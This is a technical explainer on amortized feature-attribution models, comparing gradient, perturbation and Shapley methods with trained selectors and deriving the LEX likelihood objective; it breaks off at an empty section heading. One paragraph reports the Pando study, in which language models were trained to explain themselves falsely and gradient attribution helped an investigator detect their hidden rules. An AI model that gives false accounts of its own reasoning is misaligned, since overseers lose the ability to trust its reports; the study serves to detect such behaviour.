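# Amortized explanation models: networks trained to produce feature-importance maps in one forward pass

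## Importance maps computed input by input, and importance maps predicted by a network

A trained image classifier gives a photograph a score for each class but doesn't indicate which parts of the photograph produced those scores. Feature attribution is the branch of machine learning that tries to identify those parts. A *feature* is one part of an input, such as a pixel or patch of an image, a word in a text or a column of a table. An attribution method assigns a number to every feature of a particular input, and these numbers together form an *importance map*. Importance maps for images are usually called saliency maps and displayed as heat maps over the picture. The model whose predictions are being explained is called the *target model*.

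Most attribution methods are *per-input methods*, which compute each map from scratch. With an amortized explanation model, a developer instead trains a second network once, over many inputs, and that network then outputs a map for any new input in a single forward pass. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much computation the per-input methods need and on what their maps mean.

Suppose the target model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and it gives "junco" the highest score for a photograph of a junco (a small grey songbird) on a branch. The photograph is 224 pixels on a side, so it has 50,176 pixels, or 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

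### One backward pass: gradients and Grad-CAM

Neural network training relies on backpropagation, which computes the derivative of an output with respect to everything upstream of it in one sweep from output to input. Gradient saliency extends the sweep to the pixels. The user runs the photograph forward through the model, takes the junco score $S(x)$, and runs backward to obtain

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

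Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the junco score changes as one pixel changes and the others stay fixed. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that in a linear model $S(x)=w\cdot x$ the gradient is $w$ for every photograph.

Several variants are designed to fix weaknesses of the raw gradient. One weakness is saturation, which means that where the score has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for pixels the score depends on. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often a black image, to the photograph, and multiplies the average by the photograph minus the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies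 of the photograph. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward sweep by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU (a unit that passes positive values on and outputs zero otherwise).

Grad-CAM stops the backward sweep early, at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each of which responds to some kind of visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per grid, and then adds the grids up:

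$$\alpha^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the result is a smooth blob, typically over the bird. The cost is again one forward pass and one (shortened) backward pass.

### Many forward passes: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

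Occlusion needs no derivatives. The user covers one patch with a grey square, runs the model again, records how far the junco score falls, and repeats this for each patch. The junco photograph requires 196 calls to the model, plus one for the intact image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces the procedure to Zeiler and Fergus (2014), and plain gradient maps to Simonyan and colleagues (2013). Because occlusion hides one patch at a time, it can miss features that duplicate each other. If the bird's head and tail are each enough to identify it, covering only one leaves the score unchanged. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) list this tendency to underestimate importance among the faults of perturbation methods, along with the computation they require.

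LIME hides many patches at once. It draws a set of random *masks*, vectors of zeros and ones with one entry per patch, where 1 shows the patch and 0 hides it. It runs the target model $f$ on the photograph under each mask and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{w_0,\dots,w_M}\ \sum_i \pi(m_i)\Big(f(x_{m_i})-w_0-\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,m_{ij}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $x_{m_i}$ is the photograph under mask $m_i$, and the weight $\pi(m_i)$ is larger for masks that hide little, so the fit is best near the original photograph. The coefficient $w_j$ is the importance of patch $j$. Each perturbed copy requires one call to the model. An ordinary least-squares fit with 196 patches and an intercept needs at least 197 copies, and a stable fit needs many more.

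The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. In attribution the $M$ features of the set $U$ play that part. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when an input shows only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{S\subseteq U\setminus\{j\}}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

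The bracket is the marginal contribution of $j$, which is how much the output rises when $j$ is added to the features already shown. The weights make $\phi_j$ the average of that contribution over all orders of adding the features. The values sum to $v(U)-v(\varnothing)$, so they split the whole change in output among the features.

Computing Shapley values exactly means evaluating the model on every subset of patches, which requires $2^M$ evaluations for $M$ patches (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient XAI Techniques*). For 196 patches this is about $10^{59}$, so in practice the values are estimated by sampling. The user hides every patch, reveals them one by one in a random order, and credits each with the change in score when it appears. Averages over many orders approach the Shapley values. One order takes about 196 model calls, and a hundred orders take nearly 20,000. SHAP,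 the best-known family of estimators, includes a version that fits a weighted linear regression to masked copies of the input, much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Chuang and colleagues report that one SHAP explanation of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image takes about 27 seconds. At that rate, explaining the 10,000 test images would take 75 hours.

Besides requiring a lot of computation, occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values all run the model on images with parts removed. The model's training included no such images, so nothing constrains its outputs on them.

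### A network that outputs the map

A *learned explainer* moves the work into a training phase. The design that Jethani and colleagues describe has two networks. The *selector* takes the whole photograph and outputs a probability distribution over masks, in the simplest case one independent probability per patch. The *predictor* takes the masked photograph and predicts the target. Each training step draws a mask from the selector, hides the patches that the mask marks with 0, and compares the predictor's output with the target. It then adjusts the weights to keep predictions accurate while the selector shows few patches, an objective that *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) formulates as maximum likelihood. After training on the whole training set is complete, the user feeds the junco photograph to the selector, which outputs 196 probabilities that form the importance map. This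 takes one forward pass and no calls to the target model.

What the map explains depends on the training target. If the target is the output of an existing model, the selector learns which patches support that model's predictions, a setting *Explainability as statistical inference* calls post-hoc. If the target is the true label and the selector and predictor are trained from scratch (in-situ), the map concerns the data and these two new networks rather than an existing model.

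"Amortized" is an accounting term for spreading a one-off cost over the period in which it pays off. If training takes computing time $T$ and a forward pass of the selector takes $c$, then $N$ maps take an average of $T/N+c$ each, which falls towards $c$ as $N$ grows. A per-input method takes as long for the millionth map as for the first. Once trained, a network can be much faster than such a method. On the Adult data set, a census table with 13 features, Chuang and colleagues report 5.85 seconds per row for exact Shapley values, 0.99 seconds for SHAP with 4,000 permutations, and 0.00015 seconds for the learned explainer CoRTX.

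The same comparison shows that the faster method can be less accurate. CoRTX's error against the exact values was 0.007, more than three times SHAP's 0.0021. Chuang and colleagues attribute such losses generally to fitting a network to the whole distribution of explanations, rather than concentrating on any single input. But amortized explainers do not always do worse. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), an explainer trained once for image classifiers was competitive with methods that optimise each map separately, and sometimes beat them.

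### What each score measures

So far the methods look like slower and faster ways to the same picture. They are not, and a two-patch example is enough to show it. Let $x_1$ stand for the evidence in the patch with the junco's head and $x_2$ for the evidence in the patch with its tail, each 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and let the model's score be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2).$$

The head patch or the tail patch alone brings the score to its maximum, and both are visible in the photograph. The gradient is zero for both patches because the score has levelled off, so a small change in either has no effect. Occlusion also gives zero for both, because the score stays at its maximum when only one is hidden. The Shapley value is ½ for each, because a patch contributes 1 when it comes first in the order and 0 when it comes second. LIME with equal weights on the four possible masks also gives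 slopes of ½. A selector penalized slightly for each patch it shows will show one and hide the other, since one is enough, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

| Method | Cost of one map of the junco | What a score measures | Scores of head and tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Sensitivity to a small change in the feature | 0 and 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward and 1 shortened backward pass | Weighted activity in the last convolutional layer | Needs a convolutional network |
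| Occlusion | 197 forward passes | Drop in score when only this patch is hidden | 0 and 0 |
| LIME | 1 forward pass per copy, at least 197 | Slope of a linear fit around the input | ½ and ½ |
| Sampled Shapley values | About 196 forward passes per order | Average contribution over all orders | ½ and ½ |
| Selector | 1 forward pass, after training | Membership of a small subset that suffices to predict | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 |

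Each of these maps is correct, but they show different things. A gradient measures local sensitivity, a Shapley value measures average contribution, and a selector picks out a subset of the input that is sufficient for the prediction. Someone who reads the selector's map as a list of everything that influenced the model will wrongly conclude that the tail played no part. The gradient map is also misleading, because it is blank in a region the model depends on heavily.

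The disagreement comes from the curvature of $f$. For a linear model, with hidden features set to zero, occlusion, Shapley values and gradient × input all give $w_jx_j$. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a more general result for methods that meet three common axioms: the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores. For a smooth model, the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under one further continuity condition, the bound on the remainder grows in proportion to the model's largest curvature. The choice among these methods therefore hardly matters for a nearly linear model but can matter a great deal for a strongly curved one. Taimeskhanov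 and Garreau also note that the field has no consensus on what a correct explanation is.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions, such as hiding features, and if the model's training covered those interventions. Gradients fail the first condition because a local slope does not predict the effect of hiding a whole patch. Perturbation methods fail the second because the model was not trained on inputs with parts hidden. A predictor trained on masked inputs can in principle meet the second condition, which is one of the better arguments for training a network to produce the maps.

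### Tests of gradient maps

Computing a gradient map takes about as much compute as a selector's forward pass, so selectors have a speed advantage only over occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values. Jethani and colleagues accept this and criticize gradient maps as inaccurate instead, citing two studies from 2018 and 2019.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. In the first experiment, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them (over 95% accuracy on the training data, chance on the test data) and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that stays the same in either experiment cannot help anyone debug the model. The networks included Inception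 v3 on ImageNet and smaller ones on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed under random weights and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fell in between. The outline of a junco stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, although the correlation between signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the visible outline to multiplication by the input, which adds the image's structure to the map regardless of the gradient. Jethani and colleagues cite the study as showing that "even random model parameters and targets provide seemingly acceptable explanations".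 This is accurate for Guided Backpropagation but too broad as a general claim, since plain gradients passed both experiments.

The failures have also been challenged. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that an MNIST picture contains only one digit, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both correctly highlight it. They built tasks without this confound. In one, each picture joined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed. They concluded that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised randomising from the output layer down.

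Researchers still run the test, but they expect less from it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges the criticism, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A pass can still settle the narrow question of whether maps depend on the model. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a method that searches for sufficient pixels produced maps that looked suspiciously like edge drawings, but it passed. After full randomisation of the weights, the new masks overlapped the old ones by only 0.042 (intersection over union, on 100 ImageNet images).

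The other study, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether the pixels that a map ranks highest carry the information. Deleting those pixels, the obvious test, lowers accuracy partly because the damaged pictures look like nothing in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this effect. A ResNet-50 network that scored 76.68% on intact ImageNet pictures dropped to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. A network trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

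Their remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the result, and records its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. They applied it to 18 estimators on three image data sets, with five networks per setting. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every fraction removed, from 10% to 90%, and SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients of the noisy copies, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients. Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion were not among the 18, so the negative result applies to particular ways of ranking pixels by gradient, not to gradient-based explanation as a whole.

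ROAR tends to give smoother importance maps better scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested this by blurring maps before scoring them. Blurring uses neither the model nor the data, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet in the paper's 2026 revision, Gaussian blur improved the mean ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. The shape of the deleted region explains much of this. On CUB-200, a data set of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was deleted, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found the effect. Grad-CAM was among the best methods under ROAR, and another method matched it once its maps were smoothed.

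The best-performing maps in Hooker and colleagues' study tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the removed region may account for part of their advantage. The bias does little to explain why plain gradients did worse than a random ranking, since the random ranking removed scattered pixels. Jethani and colleagues identified a separate flaw in using ROAR to evaluate selectors. If a selector has learned to signal the class through its choice of pixels, the retrained network can learn that signal too.

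More recent results depend heavily on the setting. Two application papers scored Grad-CAM by deletion on 200 images each, where a smaller area under the curve means that the prediction collapses sooner. Grad-CAM scored 0.081 on hand signs, against 0.211 for random deletion, in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026). On diseased leaves, in *AgroVisNet* (2026), it scored 0.356 against 0.225, worse than random, though it was slightly better than random on the reverse test, which restores pixels in order of importance. *AgroVisNet* attributes the failure to the leaf, which fills most of the frame and spreads the evidence across it. Neither paper used retraining, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies to their figures as well.

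The best recent evidence for gradients comes from text. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow hidden decision rules over ten named fields, such as a car's year and colour. An automated investigator saw ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other answers. When models had been trained to explain themselves falsely or not at all, gradient attribution raised the investigator's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, three tools that read a network's internal activity, gave no reliable gain. The rules used at most four of the ten fields, and finding those is far easier than finding the relevant pixels among 50,176. But the true rule was known in every case, so the study could test gradients without deleting pixels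 or retraining networks.

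## Stating the explanation task as regularised maximum likelihood

*Explainability as statistical inference* trains the selector by maximum likelihood, which chooses the model parameters that make the observed data most probable. Its model, LEX ("latent variable as explanation"), treats the mask as an unobserved variable that helps determine the label. The training data contain photographs and labels but no masks, so training has to find a distribution over masks under which the observed labels are probable.

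### From an ordinary predictor to an average over masks

LEX starts from an ordinary predictor with no explanation attached. A neural network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ takes the input $x$ and outputs the parameters of a distribution $\Phi$ over the target $y$:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\Phi\big(y\mid f_\theta(x)\big).$$

$\Phi$ gives one probability per class for classification and is usually a normal distribution for regression. The maximum likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ that maximises the sum of $\log p_\theta(y^n\mid x^n)$ over the $N$ training examples. In classification, this is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss.

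LEX then adds a mask $z\in\{0,1\}^M$ over the $M$ features and a selector $g_\gamma$ with its own weights $\gamma$, whose output defines the distribution $p_\gamma(z\mid x)$. With one independent probability per feature, $\pi_j=g_\gamma(x)_j$, that distribution is:

$$p_\gamma(z\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{M}\pi_j^{z_j}(1-\pi_j)^{1-z_j}.$$

The importance map is the average mask, $\mathbb{E}[z\mid x]$, which under independence is just the list of probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M$.

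The predictor still expects an input of full size, so something has to stand in for the hidden features. LEX builds a completed input $\tilde x$, in which $\tilde x_j=x_j$ wherever $z_j=1$ and an imputed value fills the place wherever $z_j=0$. That value can be a constant, such as grey, or a random draw that depends on the visible features. With random draws, the prediction under a given mask is an average over them:

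$$p_\theta(y\mid x,z)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p(\tilde x\mid x,z)}\big[p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big].$$

The selector usually leaves several masks possible, and the prediction of the whole model averages over those as well:

$$p_{\theta,\gamma}(y\mid x)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}^M}p_\gamma(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,z).$$

Suppose the junco photograph has only two patches, the head and the tail, and the predictor gives "junco" a probability of 0.10 when both are hidden, 0.90 when only one is visible and 0.95 when both are visible. A selector that outputs ½ for each patch makes the four masks equally likely, so the model's probability for "junco" is the average, (0.10 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.95)/4, or about 0.71.

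The log-likelihood of the training set is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\gamma)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{z}p_\gamma(z\mid x^n)\,p_\theta(y^n\mid x^n,z).$$

The inner sum runs over all $2^M$ masks, as many as an exact Shapley value requires, so nobody computes it exactly for a photograph.

### A price per feature or a fixed number of features

Maximising the likelihood alone does not require the selector to hide any features. The selector can put all its probability on the mask of ones, which turns LEX back into the ordinary predictor. The expected log-likelihood is highest when the model's label probabilities equal the true ones given $x$, and a flexible enough predictor that receives all of $x$ can reach them. With such a predictor, a selector that hides features can at best match the expected log-likelihood of the mask of ones.

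Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, describe the same problem for text, where the selector may keep every word and leave a standard classifier. The starting weights or the training procedure sometimes hide features anyway. In one of the LEX experiments the earlier method INVASE still showed very few pixels when the penalty was close to zero. But *Explainability as statistical inference* regards relying on this as leaving the matter to chance, and adds a regulariser:

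$$\max_{\theta,\gamma}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log\sum_{z}p_\gamma(z\mid x^n)\,p_\theta(y^n\mid x^n,z)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\gamma(\cdot\mid x^n)}[R(z)]\Big].$$

$R(z)$ measures the mask's size and must increase whenever the mask shows an additional feature, and $\lambda>0$ sets its weight. In most methods, $R(z)$ is the number of ones in the mask, so its expected value under independence is $\sum_j\pi_j$. Text models sometimes add a penalty for every switch between shown and hidden words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

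Alternatively, one can drop $\lambda$ and restrict the selector to masks with exactly $k$ ones. The experiments in *Explainability as statistical inference* mostly do this, because $k$ is easier to choose than $\lambda$. In one of its test sets, each image shows a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing, and only the digit determines the label. About 19% of a digit picture's pixels are lit, so a sensible mask shows roughly 10% of the combined image. No comparable estimate exists for $\lambda$. Over a grid of ten values from 0.01 to 100, the selection rate at a given $\lambda$ depended heavily on how the model filled in hidden pixels, and also on how gradients were estimated. Two methods compared at equal $\lambda$ would therefore produce masks of different sizes.

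A fixed count $k$ is a poor fit when inputs differ in how many features they need. In a widely used synthetic test, eleven random numbers determine a label, and the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others matter. In one version, some rows need three features and others need five. Setting $k=5$ selects at least two wrong features on every row that needs three, while setting $k=3$ leaves out at least two relevant features on every row that needs five. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) point out in *Hide&Seek* that this inflates the measured error of methods with a fixed count. A penalty instead lets the number of selected features vary from row to row.

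Several text models combine the two ideas:

- Bastings and colleagues choose a target selection rate $r$ and let training adjust $\lambda$ until the expected rate matches it, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation. On beer reviews their model kept 13% of the words to predict the rating for look and 7% for smell. The constraint applies to the expected rate, so a single review can keep more or less than that.
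- *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) charges nothing until the selected text passes a set length.
- *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) fixes a prior probability for showing a sentence and penalises the selector's probabilities for departing from it.

The last of these changes both the size of the mask and what the scores mean, and the reason depends on which objective the training actually maximises.

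### The Jensen bound

The log-likelihood is awkward to train on because the logarithm stands outside the average over masks. Most methods move it inside. The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the log of an average is at least the average of the logs:

$$\log\sum_{z}p_\gamma(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\;\ge\;\sum_{z}p_\gamma(z\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z).$$

The right-hand side is the *Jensen bound*. It is a plain average, so a single random mask gives an unbiased estimate of it, but not of the left-hand side. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all train their selectors on versions of this bound. Ellinson and colleagues derive the same loss differently. They look for a small subset of features that predicts the label as well as the whole input does, and measure the shortfall by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions. The part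 of the divergence that depends on the subset is the expected value of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$, so minimising the divergence maximises the bound.

The two sides can differ a lot. Suppose the selector finds two masks equally likely, and the true label gets probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The average probability is 0.5, so the log-likelihood is $\log 0.5=-0.69$ (natural logarithms throughout). The bound is

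$$\tfrac12\log 0.9+\tfrac12\log 0.1=\tfrac12(-0.105-2.303)=-1.20.$$

If the label's probability under the bad mask falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the log-likelihood falls only from −0.69 to −0.80, because the good mask keeps the average probability at 0.45. The bound drops to −3.51. Training on the bound penalises every bad mask the selector might draw, whereas training on the likelihood penalises only a low average probability. If the selector puts all its probability on the good mask, both objectives equal −0.11.

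Averaging the predictions of several random masks before taking the log gives intermediate objectives. The value in the first example is −0.95 with two masks per step, and it approaches −0.69 as the number of masks grows. *Explainability as statistical inference* uses ten masks and reports that the tighter bound improves classification and selection.

In *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) compared training on the exact likelihood with training on the bound, using networks with the same architecture. In their German-to-English translation task, the selector picks one word of the source sentence for each word of the translation. There are only as many choices as words in the source sentence, so they could compute both objectives exactly by summing over every choice. Training on the exact likelihood gave a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human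 translations) of 33.29, against 31.40 for the bound. In answering questions about images, accuracy was 60.33 against 57.60. Random sampling can't explain the difference, because neither objective involved any in these runs. However, the study measured predictions, and a model that predicts better may not necessarily select more informative words.

### Lambda as a price in log-likelihood units

The bound makes it possible to state what $\lambda$ does to a single feature. This account of $\lambda$, and the account of fractional scores after it, are fresh derivations from the formulas rather than results taken from the papers. Let $R(z)$ count the features shown and let the selection probabilities be independent. Hold the predictor and all the other probabilities fixed, and write $z_{-j}$ for the other entries of the mask. The slope of the penalised bound with respect to $\pi_j$ is

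$$\mathbb{E}_{z_{-j}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z_{-j},z_j{=}1)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z_{-j},z_j{=}0)\big]-\lambda .$$

The expectation is the average gain in log-likelihood from showing feature $j$, over the random choices for the other features. Training raises $\pi_j$ if this gain exceeds $\lambda$ and lowers it otherwise. So $\lambda$ is a price. Given the others shown, a feature stays in the mask if it adds more than $\lambda$ to the log-probability of the label. At $\lambda=0.1$ it must raise that probability by about 10%, and at $\lambda=0.69$ it must double it. (If the same kind of input occurs with different labels, the gain is an average over those labels.)

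The two-patch junco shows how the mask changes with the price. The last three columns give the log-probability minus $\lambda$ for each patch shown.

| Patches shown | Probability of "junco" | Log-probability | $\lambda=0.05$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.303 | −2.303 | −2.303 | **−2.303** |
| Head or tail | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.155 | **−0.605** | −2.605 |
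| Both | 0.95 | −0.051 | **−0.151** | −1.051 | −5.051 |

The first patch shown is worth 2.20 and the second adds only 0.05. With a penalty of 0.5 per patch, the best mask therefore shows one patch, and the other scores zero even though it would be worth 2.20 on its own. A zero in the map means that the feature would add less than its penalty *given the rest of the mask*.

The same rule can reject features that are useful only in combination. Suppose two features leave the label's probability at 0.5 unless both are visible, when it becomes 1. Together they add 0.69 to the log-likelihood, which exceeds their penalty of 0.6 at $\lambda=0.3$. But the slope for the first feature is 0.69 times the second's selection probability, minus 0.3, which is negative when that probability is below 0.43. If both selection probabilities start at 0.4, training therefore drives them to zero.

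Joint training makes this worse at the beginning, because no feature helps an untrained predictor, yet the penalty applies from the first step. Ellinson and colleagues observed that favouring small masks too strongly early on traps training in poor solutions. They raise the penalty gradually, with $\lambda_t=(t/T)^2\lambda_{\max}$ at pass $t$ of $T$ through the data, and report a lower final loss.

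Values of $\lambda$ are comparable across papers only if the papers define the penalty the same way. Ellinson and colleagues divide the size of the mask by the number of features, so with 196 patches, a $\lambda$ of 1 would give a penalty of about 0.005 per patch.

### Reading a fractional score

When a selector is trained with independent probabilities, some map made only of zeros and ones maximises the penalised bound, so the bound doesn't support reading outputs such as 0.7 and 0.4 as degrees of importance. The slope above depends on the other probabilities but not on $\pi_j$ itself. With the others fixed, the penalised bound is therefore a straight line in $\pi_j$ and reaches its maximum at 0 or 1. Any fractional map can be turned into a map of zeros and ones, without lowering the bound, by moving each of the $M$ scores to 0 or 1 in turn. The general result is known in set optimisation,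 where *Submodular Functions* (2009) states it for the expected value of any function of a randomly drawn set whose elements enter independently.

If a selector could output any probabilities for each photograph and were fully trained, its scores would all be 0 or 1, apart from exact ties. The same holds when the number of selected features is fixed at $k$, because an average over masks of size $k$ can't exceed the value of the best one. A score of 0.7 must therefore come from a tie, incomplete training or a limit on the probabilities the selector can output.

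One cause is unfinished training. In the two-patch example at $\lambda=0.5$, if the selector starts with equal scores for head and tail, the slopes are also equal, so the scores move together until both slopes reach zero at a score of 0.79 each. The penalised bound there is −0.96, compared with −0.61 when only one patch is shown. A slight difference between the scores would grow until one was 1 and the other 0, but training may stop before that happens.

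Limited capacity also produces these scores. If the selector can't distinguish the two patches, it must give them the same score, and the best score it can give both is 0.79. A network's output also varies continuously with its input, so as a photograph in which a patch is worth showing changes gradually into a similar one in which it isn't, the patch's score passes through every intermediate value.

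The restriction that a shared network imposes is sometimes useful, though. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models* (2020) trains a network to mask a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each word at each layer. When the same method optimised the masks for a single example without the shared network, it masked every hidden state. An unrestricted optimum of the training objective can evidently be a worse explanation than a restricted one.

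Deng and colleagues provide some empirical support for the zeros and ones. The entropy of their trained selectors, which is zero when a selector always makes the same choice for a given input, was 0.05 after training on the bound and 0.82 after training on the exact likelihood. Their task had no penalty and allowed one selection at a time, but the argument still applies because it requires only that the objective be an average over selections.

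The exact likelihood can have fractional optima because the log of an average is not a straight line in $\pi_j$. Take a single feature that raises the label's probability from 0.2 to 0.9, at a price of $\lambda=1$. The gain in log-probability is 1.50, so the bound favours always showing it. The penalised log-likelihood is

$$\log(0.2+0.7\pi)-\pi,$$

which peaks at $\pi=0.71$ with a value of −1.07, against −1.11 for always showing the feature and −1.61 for never showing it. Showing it in 71% of draws secures most of the average at 71% of the price. Here the score does rise with the feature's usefulness, but it also falls as $\lambda$ rises, so that 0.71 isn't a property of the feature alone.

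Other penalties can make fractional scores meaningful under the bound as well. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the selector's probability $\pi_j$ and the prior probability $r$. That penalty is curved. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_j}=\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\frac{\Delta_j}{\beta},$$

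where $\Delta_j$ is the average gain from showing feature $j$. With $r=0.1$, a useless feature scores 0.1, one whose gain is 2.2 times $\beta$ scores 0.5, and one with twice that gain scores 0.9. These scores are graded measures of the gain, still relative to whatever else the mask shows.

The selector in Hide&Seek outputs a score $m_j$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the predictor receives $m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat x_j$, where $\hat x_j$ is a random replacement value. A score of 0.7 means that the predictor receives 70% of the feature's value plus 30% of the replacement value. Because the scores are mixing weights and not probabilities, the straight-line argument doesn't apply.

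Ellinson and colleagues count a feature as important when its score exceeds 0.5 in Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X. This threshold is a convenient way to round scores that have not reached 0 or 1, but it is not always safe. If head and tail both score 0.45, the threshold selects neither, although 70% of the masks drawn from those scores show at least one of them. Rounding the scores one at a time and recomputing the slopes after each avoids this problem.

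### What the fitted mask distribution represents

The distribution $p_\gamma(z\mid x)$ looks like a set of beliefs about which explanation is correct, and the language of latent variables encourages the comparison. In Bayesian terms it is a prior, since the selector computes it without seeing the label. The posterior follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(z\mid x,y)=\frac{p_\gamma(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,z)}{p_{\theta,\gamma}(y\mid x)}.$$

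In the example with label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the prior gives each mask a probability of ½, and the posterior gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence from this prior to this posterior is 0.51, which equals the gap between the log-likelihood of −0.69 and the Jensen bound of −1.20. The gap always equals this divergence, so the bound is looser the more that seeing the label would change the probabilities of the masks.

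Some methods train a separate network to approximate the posterior. *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) gives that network both the input and the label. Deng and colleagues do the same in translation, and show an example where using the next words of the translation corrects selections that the prior got wrong. But even a perfect posterior would only rank masks under the fitted model. It would not give the probability that a mask is the true explanation, because the person who labelled the photograph never drew one.

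This limits what LEX gains from being a statistical model. *Explainability as statistical inference* says that LEX inherits the properties of maximum likelihood, such as consistency and efficiency. Consistent estimates approach the true parameter values as the data grow, and efficient estimates are as precise as possible in large samples. The standard theorems assume that the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data, and identifiable, meaning that different settings give different probabilities to the data.

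Neither condition holds in general for the masks. When the junco's head and tail are equally good evidence, always showing the head and always showing the tail have the same likelihood, so more photographs won't distinguish them. The penalty doesn't distinguish them either, since both show one patch. The penalty also changes what the fit converges to, because the objective subtracts $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R(z)]$ for every example. The penalty therefore grows in step with the likelihood and doesn't fade in large samples. More data bring the fit closer to the best trade-off between likelihood and penalty for the chosen $\lambda$.

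A high value of the objective does not prove that a mask is good. The selector's input includes the features it hides, so the pattern of its mask can encode information about them. Ellinson and colleagues prove that the usual loss can favour leaving out an important feature when the predictor can infer the relevant information from this pattern.

### The four training regimes

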